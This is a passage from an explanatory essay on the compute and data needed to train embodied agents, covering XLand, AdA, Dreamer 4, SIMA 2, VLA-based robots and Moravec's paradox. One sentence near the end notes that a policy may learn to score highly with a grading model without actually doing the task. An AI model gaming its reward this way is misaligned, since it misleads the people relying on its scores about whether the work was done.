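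The waiting time would be much harder to manage. At human speed, these 7,400 updates would take over 600 years, and Cheng and colleagues found that extra attempts don't make up for too few updates. Software tasks may be able to run much faster than a person works, but projects that involve waiting for a cake to bake or a patient to recover can't.

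## Can agents with bodies become general at feasible cost?

A real robot can't practise faster than real time, so researchers who want one agent to learn many physical skills often train it in simulation first. DeepMind tried this, starting from random parameters, first in an environment called XLand and then with an agent called AdA.

### Many tasks in one simulator

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, which generates three-dimensional playgrounds with ramps, loose objects and other players. An agent sees through a first-person camera and can move around and pick things up. Its goal combines simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "see the opponent", and the agent earns a point for every time step on which the goal is met. The simulator can check these relations itself, so nobody has to write a reward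 for each task.

Most tasks generated at random would be too easy or too hard to learn from, so the system tried each task ten times with the agent and ten times with random actions before using it. It kept a task only if random actions did badly and the agent usually beat them but rarely scored high. Early in training, agents also earned points for reversing a goal they had just achieved, which encouraged them to keep changing things. Without these aids, an agent that started from scratch learned nothing useful.

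According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the fifth and last generation trained on 3.4 million tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. The agent then scored at least one point out of a possible 900 on every unseen test task that a person could solve. That is a low bar, and a better measure is its average of 585 points on tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, which never came up in training.

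The agent failed when a task broke a pattern that had held throughout training. For example, the training worlds had no pits that an agent couldn't climb out of. When a test put a chasm between the agent and its target, the agent fell in instead of building a ramp across. In another world it made a ramp, but only after throwing objects around until a slab happened to land in a useful place.

The broad training also let the agent learn new tasks with less practice. Stooke and colleagues gave it 30 more minutes of practice on each of several hand-written tasks, and its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. An agent that started from random parameters reached 9% in the same time and never scored on most of the tasks.

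DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent, AdA, to work out unfamiliar tasks by experiment (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). They added rules to XLand that the agent often couldn't see. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a new object when they came close together. AdA had up to six tries at each training task and kept its memory between tries, so it could earn more reward by exploring in the early tries and then using what it had found. After training, its parameters stayed fixed, and it adapted to new tasks using only its memory.

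AdA did better with more tries on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. The team also compared it with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks, and AdA improved at least as fast as they did from one try to the next. The comparison is imperfect, because the people reported lag and the scores are relative to a version of AdA that had practised on the tasks. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In one, the player has to use a third object to push two others together, because either one is destroyed if the player touches it. Such situations were extremely rare in AdA's training.

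| | XLand agent, 2021 | AdA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 3.4 million | Drawn from a pool of 25 billion |
| Steps of experience | 200 billion | 100 billion |
| The same experience in real time | about 850 years | about 420 years |
| Training compute, without the simulator | at most 4 × 10^21 FLOP | about 2 × 10^21 FLOP |

The first compute figure is for one agent of the last generation, assuming that its eight TPUs (Google's AI chips) ran at peak speed throughout. The second is the team's count of FLOP per step multiplied by the number of steps. It leaves out a smaller agent that AdA imitated at the start, which added about 5%.

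AdA used about 250,000 times less compute than Grok 4, so a developer could afford a far larger run. But training on more of the same tasks probably wouldn't produce general physical competence. XLand's rules allow over 10^40 tasks, but AdA's tasks are all built from four shapes, three colours and a few relations such as touching, holding and seeing. The agents also have no fingers and lift objects with a kind of beam, so they could master every one of those tasks without learning to tie a knot.

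### Practice inside a learned model

Programmers would have to extend XLand by hand for each new kind of skill. A world model avoids some of that work. It is a network that learns from recordings to predict what an agent will observe after each action, and RL can use its predictions in place of a simulator.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used one to train an agent called Dreamer 4 for the video game Minecraft:

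1. They trained the world model on videos of the game, only some of which needed to include the player's actions.
2. They trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions, and a reward model to predict the rewards.
3. They improved the policy by RL on sequences that the world model generated, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation policy.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. This takes a sequence of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from 100 times more data. (Being first to get a diamond doesn't mean getting one reliably.)

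Practice in a world model takes much more computation than practice in an ordinary simulator. On one GPU, Dreamer 4's world model generates one scene in real time, while Rudin's simulated walking robots gained experience about 2,400 times faster than real time. The tasks are very different, and generating many scenes at once might narrow the gap. If a GPU does 10^15 FLOP/s, a year of practice in the world model takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

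Even so, a large developer could pay for a lot of this practice. The 100 years used to train OpenAI's block-turning policy would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 13,000 years used for the Rubik's cube policy would take 4 × 10^26, a little less than Grok 4's training. The run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would cover about six million years of practice. These figures leave out the computation for training the world model and updating the policy.

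The harder problem is making the simulation accurate. Hafner and colleagues report that earlier video models, such as DeepMind's Genie 3, don't reliably reproduce the precise physics of objects. A policy trained in an inaccurate simulation may learn behaviour that works only there. Dreamer 4 reduces this risk by starting each generated sequence from a recorded scene and staying close to recorded behaviour. Both measures keep the agent close to situations that the recordings cover, so more compute can't fully make up for missing data.

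*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a DeepMind agent based on Gemini, Google's language model, which practised in worlds generated by Genie 3. In one task, it had to find a lollipop in a sweet shop. A second Gemini-based model scored its attempts, and the agent then trained on them. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. Those tasks were set in towns, but its scores also rose on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes where it hadn't practised.

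This is better evidence of transfer than improvement on the practice tasks alone, but finding an object and walking to it requires little of the precise physics that Genie 3 lacks. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded. He was open-minded about its use for robots, saying in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

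### Robots that start from human data

Many developers of general-purpose robots now start with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They usually make one by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it on recordings of people operating robots. The robot can then often make a reasonable attempt at a task before any RL, just as a pretrained language model can.

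Physical Intelligence (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, added RL on real robots. The company, which develops general-purpose robot models, first trained a VLA on many tasks. For each task it wanted to improve, it then went through these steps:

1. Let the robot attempt the task, with a person stepping in to correct some mistakes.
2. Use the results to train a critic.
3. Train the VLA on the same data, with each action labelled according to how much the critic estimates it helped or hurt. The robot can then ask the model for actions of the better kind.

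With this method, robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. For some of the hardest tasks, the number completed per hour more than doubled, and the failure rate fell by about half.

Halving the failure rate matters a lot for long chores. A robot that fails each stage of a ten-stage chore 10% of the time finishes the chore 35% of the time. At a failure rate of 5%, it finishes 60% of the time. But the improvement came from collecting new data for each task. This takes less work than building a simulator and a reward from nothing, but somebody has to repeat it for every skill.

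These are also the company's own measurements, and success at a task the robot has practised doesn't show that it can do a new one. *Z-1* (2026), a paper on making RL on VLAs more efficient, cites papers on two other Physical Intelligence models, one with "open-world generalization" in its title (2025) and the other with "emergent capabilities" (2026). The most useful evidence for such claims would be success rates on unfamiliar chores in homes that contributed no training data, preferably measured by someone outside the company.

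### What limits progress

Four things could be holding robots back, and each would show up differently in experiments.

| Possible limit | What you would see if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| Compute | Larger or longer runs do better with the same data, simulator and reward |
| Robot data | Recordings from new places improve results in unseen places, but more training on the old recordings doesn't |
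| Simulator accuracy | Policies that work in simulation fail on the robot, and more realistic physics narrows the gap |
| Rewards | A better way of scoring attempts lets a robot learn tasks it couldn't learn before, with everything else unchanged |

AdA gives mixed evidence on compute. It was still improving after five weeks of training on 64 chips, and larger versions learned more from the same number of steps. But when the Adaptive Agents Team gave every version the same total compute, a medium-sized one did best. Extra compute also helped only while the tasks were rich enough. When the team trained agents only in an empty room, performance got worse once the network passed a certain size, but in varied worlds larger networks kept helping well beyond that size.

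The evidence that simulators are a limit is stronger, at least for robot hands. OpenAI's block-turning policy did far worse on the real hand than in simulation, even though 97 of its 100 years of practice went into learning to cope with possible errors in the simulator's physics. Cloth is even harder to simulate because it bends, slides and touches itself in many places. Physical Intelligence improved its laundry folding with practice on real robots, which doesn't require simulating cloth.

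Collecting enough real practice may be more feasible than it sounds. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would match AdA's 420 years of practice in about six months. Even at an illustrative price of $100,000 each, they would cost $100 million, compared with $35 billion for the New Carlisle data centre. The same robots would need nearly 16 years to match the Rubik's cube project's 13,000 years of practice. People would also have to put objects back after each attempt and repair what broke.

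The number of hours is also a poor measure of how useful the data are. A thousand robots in one warehouse would mostly record the same shelves. Homes offer more variety, but someone has to put a robot in each one. Ordinary video is far more plentiful, and Hafner and colleagues found that their world model could learn mostly from video without recorded actions. But their test was in Minecraft, where the picture shows nearly everything that matters. Video of the physical world doesn't show forces, such as how hard someone grips a jar lid to open it.

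Rewards seem to be less of an obstacle than in 2019. XLand can score billions of tasks because it has the exact position of every object, which a real robot lacks. But the scoring model in *SIMA 2* needs only a description of the task and a record of the attempt, and a person can tell whether a shirt is folded without writing a formula for it. A policy may still learn to get high scores from a grading model without doing the task, as Karpathy described for language models.

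Together, the results suggest that agents with bodies mainly lack accurate experience of touching and moving real things. More robot data would provide this experience directly, and a good enough simulator or world model could substitute for it. The shortage could ease without a large increase in compute, but buying more chips won't end the shortage.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes his explanation that the parts of the brain for sensing and movement hold the results of a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old".

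This affects how much computing power general competence would take, because pretraining on text may be a shortcut only to abstract thought. By the figures behind the evolution anchor, over 99.9% of evolution's computation took place more than 100,000 years ago. People have since written down a great deal of reasoning, but very little about how they keep their balance or hold an egg. If Moravec is right, agents might still have to learn bodily competence without that shortcut, which would take much more computing power.

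Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes a more careful version of this argument. Like Byrnes, he argues that the genome is too small to hold what an adult knows, so evolution must have improved the brain's design and way of learning, along with organs such as the eyes. He estimates that the brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP in 30 years. AI systems already use more compute and data than a brain does in that time, so where they do worse than people, the brain must have better algorithms.

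Erdil expects this advantage to be largest for abilities that are both old and important for survival. Basic communication is old, but being good at it is of little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it. Perception and movement meet both conditions. They seem easy because nearly everyone is good at them, while mathematical ability varies widely. Erdil therefore expects AI to automate software engineering and much of mathematics before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He acknowledges that the argument assumes evolution had room to keep improving the older abilities, and calls his account speculative.

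His version allows a rough test of feasibility. Suppose a brain learns everything it needs with 10^24 FLOP, and a machine with worse algorithms needs A times as much. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would then be enough if A were no more than 200,000. Across Erdil's range, that limit varies from 20,000 to 2 million. Nobody has measured A for physical competence as a whole. OpenAI's robot hand needed 100 years of practice to turn a block, while a five-year-old can do it after five years of learning that and everything else. That suggests the child has a large advantage, but one skill isn't enough to determine whether A is closer to a thousand or a million.

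### Does cheap walking refute it?

Walking is the obvious counterexample. Animals have walked on land for more than 300 million years, and their survival has depended on it, so it meets both of Erdil's conditions. Yet training a humanoid robot to walk takes at most 7 × 10^16 FLOP. Training Grok 4, whose abilities are supposedly easier, took several billion times as much computation.

That ratio exaggerates the case, because the two systems learned different amounts. Grok 4 covers thousands of subjects, while the robot learned one way of getting about. Somebody also told the robot how fast to go and in which direction, whereas an animal has to choose its own route, judge whether a branch will hold its weight, and keep going with an injured leg. The engineers also gave the robot a detailed reward for a good gait and a simulator accurate enough for feet on firm ground. The robot's walking therefore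 shows that this part of an old skill can be learned with little computing power, but it doesn't show the same for everything a goat does on a cliff.

Comparing two bodily skills is fairer, and the result also goes against the simple form of the paradox. Training OpenAI's hand to turn a block took up to 6 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 1,000 times the upper estimate for the walking humanoid. According to the paradox, it should have taken less compute, because skilled handling of objects is much more recent in our ancestry than walking. How long evolution spent on a skill seems to be a poor guide to how much compute is needed to train it.

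The difference between simulation and reality is a better guide. In the Isaac Gym experiments, a simulated hand learned to rotate a cube in about an hour, compared with 15 minutes for the walking humanoid. The skill took much more compute when it had to work on a physical hand, whose many sliding contacts are hard to model. This fits part of Erdil's account, since he includes sense organs among the things evolution improved. A person's fingertips detect a slip as it begins. A robot hand without good touch sensors lacks that information, and extra training compute can't supply it.

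*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes a more general objection, that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to look like a pattern. This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law, but it doesn't show that robots will be cheap to train, since handling objects is just as hard whichever other tasks researchers choose to study.

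The essay's better evidence comes from computer vision. Object recognition is an ancient ability and was a standard example of the paradox until performance jumped around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind the jump before Moravec's book came out. AlexNet, the best-known system from around 2012, took only about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, going by the growth rates in OpenAI's 2018 analysis. But it also learned from over a million labelled photographs, and robots may need a similarly large and varied record of touch and force before they can learn to handle objects with little compute.
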